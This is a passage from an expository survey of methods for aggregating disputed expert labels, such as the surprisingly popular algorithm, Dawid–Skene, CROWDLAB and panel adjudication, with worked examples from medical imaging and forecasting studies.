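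When the algorithm overruled the majority, it was right about half the time. In 80 games, one method was right and the other was wrong or tied. The algorithm was right in 41 of these and the majority in 39, although in a few of the 41 the vote was tied, so there was no majority to overrule.

Sometimes the algorithm found a correct minority. In one game, 42% of participants picked the Seattle Seahawks, more than the 34% that participants had predicted on average, and Seattle won. In another, 22% picked the Cleveland Browns and the average prediction was 20%, so the algorithm chose Cleveland, which lost. With about 18 participants, one vote changes the share by more than five percentage points, so a surplus of two points is almost meaningless.

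The participants also predicted each other's choices poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between the agreement they expected and the agreement they got. The theorem assumes that people know what vote to expect in each world, which these football fans evidently didn't.

For *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three preregistered studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They measured participants' knowledge with quizzes as well as self-ratings.

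| Who made the predictions | Number of events | Majority correct | Algorithm correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: all students | 216 | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football: top scorers on a quiz | 216 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections: everyone | 110 | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections: self-rated experts | 110 | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections: top scorers on a quiz | 110 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball: mostly fans and bettors recruited online | 465 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

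The algorithm did slightly better than the majority in each group with proven knowledge. Across the two groups of top scorers and the basketball followers, it got 534 of 791 events right, while the majority got 521.5. That is about 5% fewer errors, compared with 21.3% fewer in the original study. The algorithm did worse than the majority among the full group of football students and among people who called themselves experts on politics.

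The forecasting results may understate how well the method would work on labels. Forecasts are a demanding test because nobody knows the answer yet, and an upset can make even the best-supported prediction wrong. A skin lesion is already benign or malignant when the dermatologists look at it, so some of them may have seen what the others missed. The forecasting results also suggest that raters need to know both the subject and their colleagues' likely opinions.

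### Weighting people by their predictions

The surprisingly popular algorithm gives everyone's vote and prediction the same weight as everyone else's. Several later methods ask each person to estimate the probability that a statement is true and to predict the average probability others will give. They use the predictions to adjust numerical estimates or to decide whom to trust.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes an earlier method by Palley and Soll called minimal pivoting. If the average answer is lower than people predicted, the method lowers it further by the difference, and if it is higher, the method raises it by the difference. This partly corrects for information that everyone shares, because that information affects people's predictions even more than their answers.

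Martinie and colleagues' own method, meta-probability weighting, gives more weight to people whose answer is far from what they expect others to say. If person *i* gives a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and predicts an average of *m<sub>i</sub>*, the combined estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i |p_i-m_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |p_i-m_i|}$$

In this model, someone with no useful private evidence would expect others to give the same answer as their own on average, so they would get no weight. The stronger a person's private evidence, the wider the gap between their own answer and the average answer they expect from others.

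Suppose ten people judge a false statement. Eight of them give it a 75% chance of being true, two experts give it 10%, and all ten expect the others' estimates to average 70%. The simple average is 62%. Minimal pivoting lowers it by 8 points to 54%, which still favours the wrong answer. Meta-probability weighting gives each expert a weight of 60 and everyone else a weight of 5, which produces an estimate of 26%.

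Martinie and colleagues tested the methods on 500 school science statements at five levels of difficulty, using answers from 459 people who each judged 100 statements. They pushed the combined estimates towards 0 or 100%, since averages tend to be too cautious. On an accuracy scale of 0 to 100, meta-probability weighting scored about 6 points higher than simple averaging and 3 points higher than minimal pivoting. Its gain over simple averaging reached about 9 points on the hardest statements, but on the easiest it did no better than the best alternatives. In a separate set of college basketball forecasts, it had no significant advantage, possibly because the crowd included no real experts.

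Peker (2022) proposes another correction in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*. When shared information has not biased the average answer, the share of people whose own answer is above that average should equal the share whose prediction of others' answers is above it. If more predictions than answers are above the average, the average is probably too high, and the method chooses a lower value from the answers.

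Peker tested this on forecasts of biased coin tosses, in which the experimenters controlled what information people shared. The method had the lowest error of those compared when groups had more than 30 people, but not when they were smaller. It depends on at least one person's answer being close to the truth, which is less likely in a small group.

### A false belief that is commoner than people think

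Soon after the algorithm appeared, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2017), asked how the algorithm would handle the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Suppose 10% of people believe that it does, but people predict on average that only 5% do. The algorithm would select "yes" because that answer is more popular than predicted.

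This could not happen if the theorem's assumptions held. Everyone would know that 10% of people would hold the belief if it were false and more if it were true, so nobody would predict less than 10%. An average prediction of 5% means that people have misjudged how common the belief is, which violates the assumption that they know what vote to expect.

Stuart_Armstrong stresses another condition, that more people would believe a claim if it were true than if it were false. Belief in homeopathy may fail that condition too, since it might be just as common either way. But if that were the only failure, people would correctly predict 10%, and the result would be a tie instead of a wrong answer.

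The objection is serious because believers in a fringe theory can produce the same pattern of answers as experts, so votes and predictions alone aren't enough to distinguish the two groups. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania expect to be outnumbered, and people who don't know it underestimate how many do. Believers in homeopathy may likewise know that they are outnumbered, while the majority rarely meets them and underestimates their number.

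Stuart_Armstrong replies that a conspiracy theory won't be surprisingly popular if most people know about its supporters. That is right, but the result then depends on how accurately the majority estimates the minority's size. If the 90% who reject homeopathy predict that 4% of people believe in it, the believers would have to predict 64% to bring the average prediction up to the actual 10%. Believers who correctly expect to be a small minority would predict far less, so homeopathy would be surprisingly popular.

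Something similar could happen among specialists. Some of Krause and colleagues' retina specialists flagged fatty deposits over a wider area than the protocol allowed. Other specialists who didn't know this would have predicted too few flags on the affected images, and the algorithm could then have selected the labels that broke the protocol. Finding out which definition each rater is using before asking for predictions would be safer.

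Meta-probability weighting, which weights people by the gap between their answer and their prediction of the average answer, can make the problem worse. Suppose the 10% of people who believe in homeopathy give it a 95% chance of working and expect an average answer of 10%, while everybody else gives it 2% and expects 5%. The simple average is about 11%. Minimal pivoting raises this to 17%, but meta-probability weighting, without further adjustment, raises it to 73%. This is because each believer gets a weight of 85 and each sceptic a weight of 3.

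People can also overestimate the size of a minority. Stuart_Armstrong imagines a viral headline that mocks a beauty queen for calling Canberra Australia's capital. Readers who think the capital is Sydney aren't persuaded, but they expect more gullible readers to be. They predict more votes for Canberra while the actual votes stay the same, so the correct answer is no longer surprisingly popular.

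The algorithm will return an answer to a question of values even though there is no correct answer. Stuart_Armstrong suggests that asking whether Picasso is better than Van Gogh is at most asking how each painter does by widely shared standards. A surprisingly popular answer to such a question may show only that people have misjudged each other's opinions.

### Asking annotators for predictions

Predicting a vote takes less time than a biopsy. In Prelec and colleagues' trivia study, people took an average of 17 seconds to answer a question, rate their confidence and predict the vote. The prediction takes longer when there are more possible labels. On the five-step scale for diabetic eye disease, a grader would have to estimate the share of colleagues choosing each grade. Hosseini and colleagues found that people spent more time on each question as the predictions became more detailed, but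 that a fuller prediction improved accuracy more than a fuller vote did. A project with time for only one of these should probably choose the fuller prediction.

The larger cost comes from needing more raters. The theorem describes an infinite crowd, Hosseini and colleagues collected 20 responses per question in each format, and even in the dermatology study at least 12 dermatologists rated each image. Expert labelling projects often have three readers. Going from three to 20 would take nearly seven times as many readings, and the money might be better spent on follow-up scans or tissue tests.

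In principle the algorithm can help even a panel of three. Three people drawn from the idealised Philadelphia crowd would get the right answer 70% of the time with the algorithm and 26% by majority vote. If Philadelphia had been the capital, the algorithm would have been right 86% of the time and majority vote 99%, so the algorithm would lose less on this kind of question than it gains on the other. It can't correct a unanimous panel, because nobody has voted for another answer.

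With real raters, however, one rater's prediction can decide the outcome. Suppose two of three radiologists call an image benign and each predicts that 90% of colleagues would agree. The third calls it malignant. The benign label has 67% of the votes, so the algorithm overrules it if the average prediction for benign is above 67%, which happens if the third radiologist predicts that more than 20% of colleagues would say benign. Most dissenters would probably predict at least that on a difficult image, so the algorithm would often side with them. A dissenter who wanted to win could also make sure of it by raising their prediction above 20%.

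A project with three readers could instead use the predictions to decide which disagreements to send for adjudication. Prelec told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". A radiologist who calls an image malignant but expects both colleagues to call it benign has presumably considered why they would, and still disagrees, whereas one who expects everyone to agree may have misread the image. None of these experiments tested this use of the predictions, and a reader with a mistaken theory might also expect to be outvoted, but an unnecessary second look at the image does less harm than a wrong label.

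## Estimating each expert's reliability from many answers

Vote predictions require an extra question for every item. Most labelling projects already have each rater's answers to hundreds or thousands of other items. If those answers show who is reliable, the project can weight each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, so one good rater may outvote two poor ones. But measuring accuracy normally requires the correct answers, and a project that had them would not need the votes.

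### The Dawid–Skene method

Doctors who take a history from the same patient may record different answers, and often nobody knows which is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applied the method to about 9,000 video clips of people who might be bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, describes it as a loop:

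1. Guess the true label of every item from the raters' votes.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

Each rater has a separate error rate for each true label. In step 3, Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(\text{true label is }k\mid\text{votes})\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

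Here *π<sub>k</sub>* is the share of items whose true label is *k*, *y<sub>j</sub>* is the label that rater *j* gave, and *θ<sub>j,k,y</sub>* is the chance that rater *j* answers *y* when the truth is *k*. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that a rater whose answers are unrelated to the truth has no effect on this calculation, while a biased rater can still be very informative. If a radiologist reports far too many fractures but hardly ever misses one, that radiologist's answer of "no fracture" is strong evidence that there is none.

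In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two raters choose one label and a more accurate rater chooses the other. The formula gives the dissenter an 89% chance of being right. Much of that comes from their assumption that the label the dissenter chose is the true label of 80% of all items. If both labels were equally common, the dissenter's chance would be 66%.

Their example uses known error rates, but the loop can also estimate them. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and two generalists are each right 70% of the time. All three label the same 1,000 items, the two possible labels are equally common, and the raters' errors are independent. On average, all three will agree on 470 items, the expert will disagree with both generalists on 110, and each generalist will disagree with the other two raters on 210.

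Measured against the majority labels, the expert seems to be right 89% of the time and each generalist 79%. At those rates two generalists still outweigh the expert, who has a 36% chance of being right when disagreeing with both. The method counts the expert as 36% right in those cases when it recalculates the error rates, which raises the chance to 46% in the second round and just over 50% in the third. The chance eventually settles at 78%, the correct figure for this panel, and the estimated accuracies settle at 95% for the expert and 70% for each generalist. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and after five rounds the expert's estimated accuracy is still only about 90%.

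The method needs the partial credit here. If it kept only the likelier label after each round, it would never move away from the majority labels, because the generalists win the first round.

The expert can be identified from how often each pair of labellers agrees. The expert agrees with each generalist on 68% of items, but the generalists agree with each other on only 58%. If errors are independent and everyone does better than chance, only accuracies of 95% for the expert and 70% for each generalist produce those figures.

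Estimating separate error rates for each label can matter as much as weighting the raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with three raters per item, drawn from a pool of twelve that included two adversaries. Raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. Majority voting and a rule with a single weight per rater both scored 79.4%, while Dawid–Skene, which estimates the separate error rates, scored 88.1%. In another version with no adversaries and both kinds of error equally common, its lead over the other two methods shrank to about three points.

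### Two generalists with the same mistake

Suppose the expert is always right, and the two generalists make the same mistake on 20 of 100 items and are right on the rest. The majority labels are wrong on those 20 items. Measured against them, the expert scores 80% and both generalists score 100%, although the expert's true accuracy is 100% and the generalists' is 80%. The next round gives the generalists even more weight, so the labels don't change and the method stops.

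A better starting point doesn't help. If the method begins with nearly correct estimates of 99% for the expert and 80% for the generalists, the estimated chance that the expert is right in a dispute still falls from 86% in the first round to 60% in the second and 18% in the third. This is because the method picks the error rates that make the votes most probable if errors are independent. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should disagree on about 32 items in 100. The two generalists never disagree, and without a shared cause, the only explanation is that neither makes mistakes.

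*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence as the method's key assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that each rater must behave consistently, which rules out a radiologist who is reliable on obvious fractures but not on faint ones. Passonneau and Carpenter describe how the assumptions failed in a collection of texts with the names marked. Annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, so they agreed more often on wrong answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels". That description fits the second example, but it is too harsh when errors are independent, as in the first example, where the expert's answer won despite being in the minority.

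### Breaking the loop

How well verified items correct the estimates depends on how a project uses them. Suppose somebody checks ten of the 20 disputed items and finds the expert right every time. If the project fixes those ten labels and otherwise runs the method as before, the method still gives the expert only a 16% chance of being right on each of the other ten. The checks lower the generalists' estimated accuracy to about 88%, but the method still counts their matching votes as two independent pieces of evidence.

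Estimating accuracy from the verified items alone works better. If 20 of the 100 items are chosen at random and verified, the expert would get all 20 right and each generalist would get about 16. Adding one right and one wrong answer to each score, so that nobody counts as perfect, gives the expert odds of 21 to 1 and each generalist odds of 3.4 to 1. The generalists' combined odds are 11.6 to 1, so the expert has a 64% chance of being right when they disagree. Because the generalists give identical answers, they can be counted as one voter, which raises the expert's chance to 86%.

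*Quality Control Challenges in Crowdsourcing Medical Labeling* (Hutson, Kanzheleva and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google Health team's study of doctors who graded eye images. In one dataset of 52,238 images, the team mixed in some with known answers, which exposed a poor grader who worked about six times as fast as the next fastest. Known answers were too expensive for the other datasets, so the team used Dawid and Skene's method instead. By its estimates, 19% of the images that one grader called "possible" disease should have been "present", which suggested that this grader was too cautious. The same grader rejected some images as ungradable, and 56% of those were good enough by the other graders' standards. But a careful grader whose colleagues all guessed at blurred images would have produced much the same figures.

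Adding raters helps if their errors are independent. Suppose two more join the panel, each right 85% of the time. Both would side with the expert on about 14 of the 20 disputed items, and a simple majority of the five would then get those right. Measured against the new majority labels, the expert would score about 94% and the generalists about 86%, so the scores would at least rank them correctly.

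A third approach is to change the model. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) lets items differ in how difficult they are, how easily raters can guess them, and how well they separate good raters from poor ones. Difficulty can explain why several people fail on the same item, so it should reduce confidence in the majority label, but it doesn't show that the dissenter is right. A model of schools of thought would put the two generalists in one group and count them as roughly one vote, much as Shapley and Grofman suggest for correlated voters. Every dispute then becomes one against one. This removes the false confidence in the majority, but only outside evidence can show which school is right, because the same votes are consistent with different accuracies. For example, if two voters agree on 80% of items, either one might be always right and the other 80% accurate,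 or both might be about 89% accurate with independent errors.

### Modelling individual doctors

A project can train a model to predict what each rater would say, instead of merging the labels before training. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) did this for diabetic eye disease. It used 126,522 training images, each graded on the five-step scale by at least one of 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

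The baseline model learned to predict the average opinion of the doctors who had graded each image. Guan and colleagues instead built a shared network with 31 sets of outputs. Thirty of these each predicted the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 images, and the last predicted the grades of all the other doctors combined. For a new image, the system could therefore predict what every doctor would have said, including those who never saw it, and average the predictions.

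In a second stage, the team learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. For each training image, the system combined the predictions for doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the opinions of those who had. This favours simulated doctors who make different mistakes from the others, because they improve the average more.

The test set contained 3,547 images whose labels came from adjudication by three retina specialists. None of the doctors who graded test images contributed to the training labels.

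| Training method | Wrong grade on test images |
|---|---|
| Predict the average opinion | 23.83% |
| Same, after correcting labels with estimated reliabilities | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor, then average equally | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor, then use learned weights | 20.58% |

Learned weights account for 1.28 points of the 3.25-point improvement. The other 1.97 came simply from keeping track of who gave which label. The second row used a loop similar to Dawid and Skene's to correct the labels before training and gained only 0.09 points, perhaps because each image had so few grades to reweigh. Guan and colleagues also let the weights vary from image to image, in case some doctors were better with certain cameras or stages of disease, but this did slightly worse than fixed weights. (Part of the reason the system works is that a network can outperform the noisy labels it learned from.)

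The test labels came from adjudication, so the improvement reflects more than better agreement with the training doctors. But the weights still depend on how well each simulated doctor predicts colleagues' grades. Krause and colleagues found that ophthalmologists often missed microaneurysms that retina specialists saw. A simulated doctor that reliably spotted them would predict those ophthalmologists' grades badly, so its correct grades could receive less weight.

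### Looking for a few experts in a crowd

On a specialised subject, most of a crowd may be guessing. Li, Baba and Kashima proposed "hyper questions" in 2017 to find the few people who know the answers. Baba (2018) explains in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that the method joins several questions into one and treats each person's string of answers, such as "ABC", as a single vote. It finds the most popular string for each set of questions, splits these strings back into single answers, and holds a second vote on each question.

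This works because guessers rarely match each other on a whole string of answers. Five questions with five options each have 3,125 possible strings, so the chance that at least two of 20 guessers give the same one is only about 6%. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time will both give the correct string 35% of the time, and two matching votes are usually enough to win.

Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, retested hyper questions on the six quizzes that Li and colleagues had collected, and added their own method. It measures how much more often each pair of people agrees than chance would predict, then repeatedly removes the person who agrees least with the others by this measure, until two remain. If these two give the same answer to a question, the method accepts that answer. If not, it brings people back in reverse order of removal until two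 people in the group agree.

| Quiz | Questions | People | Best person | Majority vote | Hyper questions | Last two remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24 | 50 | 79% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| English | 30 | 63 | 70% | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| IT | 25 | 36 | 84% | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Medicine | 36 | 45 | 92% | 67% | 85% | 94% |
| Pokémon | 20 | 55 | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Science | 20 | 111 | 85% | 55% | 61% | 90% |

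Both methods beat majority voting on all six quizzes, and Kawase and colleagues' method beat the best person in the crowd on three of them. But the quizzes are short, so one question is worth three to five percentage points, and the gain from hyper questions on the science quiz is about one question.

Kawase and colleagues assume in their theory that people who don't know an answer guess independently and at random, but they acknowledge that real non-experts may not. Both methods fail when non-experts share a misconception. The two generalists with the same 20 mistakes would give matching strings of answers on every set of questions and outvote the expert each time. The removal procedure would remove the expert first. These methods suit crowds whose members give scattered answers when they don't know the right one, which is more likely in a five-option quiz than when trained doctors read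 a misleading image.

### Adding a classifier's prediction

Another way to judge a disputed label is to look at how raters labelled similar items. CROWDLAB, a method from the data-quality company Cleanlab, does this by adding a classifier's prediction to the votes. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, first train an ordinary classifier on the majority labels, holding each item out of training when they make a prediction for it. They then take a weighted average:

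$$\hat p=\frac{w_M\,\hat p_M+\sum_j w_j\,\hat p_j}{w_M+\sum_j w_j}$$

The classifier's estimated probabilities are *p̂<sub>M</sub>*. For each rater, *p̂<sub>j</sub>* assigns the label they chose a probability equal to the average agreement with the majority across the dataset, and spreads the rest over the other labels. A rater's weight *w<sub>j</sub>* depends on how often they match other raters, and the classifier's weight *w<sub>M</sub>* depends on how often it matches the majority.

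All of these weights therefore come from agreement. In the example with 20 shared mistakes and two equally common labels, the expert gets a weight of 0.6 and each generalist 0.8. Suppose the classifier picks the true label every time, so it matches the majority on 80 items and has a weight of about 1.04. CROWDLAB will choose the expert's label in a dispute only if the classifier gives that label a probability above 92%. A classifier may well give a lower probability when a fifth of its training labels are wrong. If the generalists' mistake follows a visible pattern, the classifier will probably learn the mistake.

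Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, using labels from 511 people selected in order from the least accurate upwards. With the weaker of two classifiers, CROWDLAB's list of the 100 most doubtful majority labels contained about 18 times as many errors as a random selection would. The figure was 13 for Dawid–Skene and 6 for simple agreement, but 19 for the classifier alone. CROWDLAB did better than the classifier alone on longer lists of 300 and 500 labels.

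Removing the separate weights for each rater hardly changed the results, which surprised Goh and colleagues. Most of the benefit came from the classifier and from accounting for how many people had labelled each photograph, and very little came from knowing who they were. CROWDLAB is a good tool for choosing which labels to check, but these results give little reason to use it for finding experts.

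### When similarity is a sign of accuracy

Under the right conditions, a high agreement score is a good sign that a rater is accurate. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) studied yes-or-no decisions in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and a general-knowledge task. They found that people whose decisions were more similar to others' tended to be more accurate, so similarity could identify good decision-makers before the outcomes were known.

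A short calculation shows why. If errors are independent, a rater of accuracy *a* agrees with a peer of accuracy *b* when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=ab+(1-a)(1-b)=(1-b)+(2b-1)\,a$$

A rater's agreement with peers rises with the rater's own accuracy as long as the peers are right more than half the time. If the peers are right 80% of the time, a rater who is 95% accurate will agree with each of them on 77% of items, and a rater who is 70% accurate will agree on 62%. If the peers are right only 60% of the time, those rates fall to 59% and 54%, and it takes many more items to tell the two raters apart. If the peers are usually wrong, the more accurate rater agrees with them less often.

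Similarity between raters can predict their accuracy even when their errors are not perfectly independent. Quinn and colleagues' figures show that breast-screening readers share many false alarms, yet similarity still predicted accuracy in the breast-cancer data that Kurvers and colleagues used. The method depends on accurate raters resembling each other more than inaccurate ones do. Walter and Irwig consider comparing observers with the majority useful when there are many observers, and warn that assuming a senior clinician never errs biases the estimates for everyone else.

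### An expert and a copier, scored against a model

Comparison with a single model is riskier, because a rater can copy it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. An expert who is right 97% of the time and errs independently will agree with it on 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10 of items, or 87.6%, and even an expert who never made a mistake would agree with it on only 90%. A rater who copies the model's answers will score 100% for agreement while being right only 90% of the time.

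A rater who copies the model on half the items, and is independently right on 80% of the rest, will have an agreement score of 87.0%. That is almost the same as the expert's score, although this rater's accuracy is only 85%. If the project pays people by their agreement score, the expert could earn more by copying. Running Dawid–Skene on the model, the expert and a rater who always copies the model would not help, because the model and the copier always agree, as the generalists did.

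The obvious correction is to review the dissents before counting them against anyone. Of the expert's 124 dissents in every 1,000 items, a perfect reviewer will uphold 97 and reject 27. There are several ways to turn such verdicts into a score:

| Rater | True accuracy | Agreement score | Agreement plus upheld dissents | Upheld minus rejected dissents, per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 97% | 87.6% | 97.3% | +70 |
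| Full copier | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Partial copier | 85% | 87.0% | 91.0% | −50 |
| Independent rater | 80% | 74.0% | 82.0% | −100 |

Giving credit for upheld dissents is fairer to the expert, but the copier still ranks first because nobody checks the answers that the copier and the model both get wrong. Rating people by the share of their dissents that a reviewer upholds would rank someone who dissented once and was right (100%) above the expert (78%).

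Subtracting each rater's rejected dissents from their upheld ones ranks all four raters correctly. The difference equals the rater's accuracy minus the model's, because items on which they agree don't affect it. This holds even if their errors are correlated, so the project can compare raters without reviewing any agreements. To learn how accurate the model is, the project would also need to check a random sample of those agreements.

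The score depends on accurate reviews. If reviewers misjudge 10% of dissents, regardless of which side is right, the expert's score falls from +70 to +56 but the order of the raters stays the same. A bias towards the model distorts the scores more. If reviewers wrongly backed the model on 40% of the expert's correct dissents, the expert would score about −8 and appear slightly worse than the copier. Reviewers should therefore not know which label came from the model.

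## Settling disagreements by discussion and review

A project that reviews its disputed labels still has to choose who reviews them and what the reviewers see. Suppose three retina specialists grade one photograph of a diabetic patient's eye, and two of them call the damage moderate. The third switches on a dark-red filter in the viewing software, sees new vessels growing around the optic disc, and grades the disease as proliferative. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, found disagreements of this kind when they sorted 170 disputed retinal images by cause. If the vessels are there, the dissenter is right, and anyone who turns on the filter can confirm it, but some review procedures make that check more likely than others.

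### Four procedures for one photograph

If the specialists meet and talk until they agree, as Krause and colleagues had their panel do, the dissenter can ask the others to turn on the filter. But a junior specialist may not want to correct two senior ones, and late in a long session a dissenter may give in because that is the quickest way to finish.

Written rounds reduce that pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues had three specialists label each image separately, then review the disputed ones in turn. Each specialist added reasons to a shared thread and could change their label. The rounds stopped when all three agreed or when each had reviewed the image five times. If the software also hides names, as Duggan and colleagues' software did for chest X-rays, seniority counts for less. But the dissenter has to be patient, because only agreement ends the process before the limit, and has to write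 clearly. Some of the threads in Schaekermann and colleagues' study were vague, and one consisted of a single comment.

Some written procedures leave out the reasons. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Wilson, 2016) describes a version in which participants revise their answers after seeing only statistics about everyone else's. The specialists would learn that they were split two to one, but nobody would hear about the filter. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that the counterintuitive right answer to a puzzle spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Anonymity can protect dissenters, but they still need to be able to give their reasons, which are their best means of persuasion.

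A senior arbiter can overrule any number of votes. In *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, two readers graded each set of retinal images, and a senior grader made the final decision if they differed by one step or more. An arbiter who routinely uses the filter will side with the dissenter, but one who doesn't use it and never sees the dissenter's reasons will probably confirm the mistake.

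The last option is to add a new reader who hasn't seen the earlier labels. This reader feels no pressure from the first three but can't learn from them either. If 30% of specialists check the filter, the new reader has a 30% chance of backing the dissenter, which would only tie the vote at two each. Adding a reader works better when the panel starts with two readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a third person graded images on which two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether a disease was present, and the median became the consensus grade.

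A reviewer can also label the image without seeing the earlier labels, then read the earlier readers' reasons and decide whether to change their own label. The project then has one independent opinion, and the reviewer still considers the dissenter's reasons.

### When one person persuades the group

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis proposed in 1986 that whether a single correct member wins over a group depends on the answer being demonstrable, meaning that people can show it to be correct within a shared system of words or mathematics. One of their conditions is that the correct member has enough "ability, motivation, and time" to demonstrate the solution to the others.

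*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tests the claim in its title with a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

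Students tried the puzzle alone, then in groups of three to five. Only 22% solved it alone, but 63% had the right answer after discussion. In 11 groups at least one member had already solved it, and all 11 adopted that answer. In five of these, a lone member convinced colleagues who all agreed on the wrong answer. The most confident member had been wrong in four of the 11 groups and still didn't prevail. (Trouche and colleagues left out one group that rejected a correct member's answer, on the grounds that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

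Written arguments also worked in another experiment, where people solved short arithmetic puzzles and then read an argument for a different answer, transcribed from an anonymous earlier participant's spoken explanation. People who had been wrong switched to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases. Nobody switched in the 35 cases where someone had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer. This is encouraging for anonymous written rounds, although more than half of the mistaken answers were not corrected after one good argument.

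Groups don't always settle on the correct answer, even when it can be demonstrated and a member has found it. Trouche and colleagues gave three arithmetic problems to groups of ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, the correct answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody had already found it. On the third, about buying and selling a stamp, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and confident children often persuaded the group even when they were wrong. Trouche and colleagues also cite an experiment with pairs of adults on easy mathematics problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

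Sometimes the group member with the right answer never shares it. Trouche and colleagues report that Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that people who alone had the right answer were less likely to share it if they weren't confident. The chair might prevent some of this by asking every dissenter for their reasons before the discussion starts.

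### When each member has part of the evidence

Discussion is much less reliable when nobody has the whole argument. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students read descriptions of three invented candidates for student president, hand them back, and meet in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose A.

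In the other 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each student had a different two, so together the group still knew all eight good points. Only seven of these groups (18%) chose A, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred A, so no lone supporter of A won over a group. After the discussions, students remembered more good points about the winner than before, though most of them had known those points from the start.

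*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists several explanations from earlier research for why groups fail to pool what their members know. Groups spend too much time on what everyone already knows, there may be too much to remember, and people recall the facts that favour their first choice. A panel of radiologists can avoid part of the memory problem by keeping the image on the screen. But the same failure could occur if one reader has last year's scan, another knows the patient's history and a third has seen a different view. Giving all of them the full file before they label would help more than asking them to share what they know afterwards.

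One student who solves the marriage puzzle can prove the answer to the others, who can check the proof for themselves. In the election, a lone supporter of Candidate A could not prove that A was the best choice. That student knew of two good points and four bad ones, so an honest account of them would have persuaded no one. The students also had no agreed way to compare candidates. Stasser and Titus call the choice a matter of judgment, and by the "best" candidate they mean only the one that the group's combined information favoured.

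New vessels that appear under a filter and the measurement that settled the dispute over the enlarged heart are both like the proof of the puzzle. A radiologist who thinks a faint shadow looks wrong but can't explain why is more like A's lone supporter. That radiologist may be right, but more discussion is unlikely to show it, so another scan would be more useful.

Whether a group believes it has enough evidence to answer the question also matters. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students discussed a murder mystery in which different members held the critical clues. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, 67% did so, compared with 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also talked more about the critical clues.

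Telling a panel that an image has a definite answer might therefore make its members search harder. But if the image doesn't contain the answer, the same instruction could push them into a false consensus, so they also need a way to record "cannot tell". Schaekermann's *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* uses group deliberation partly to detect ambiguous items, and an item still disputed after several rounds of argument is a good candidate.

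### Remote panels and checklists

Meetings of specialists are hard to arrange, so Google researchers tested whether a panel could do the same work online. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely at times that suited them and took turns reviewing disputed images until they agreed. Two of the remote panels graded only overall severity, and two used a rubric based on individual features of the disease.

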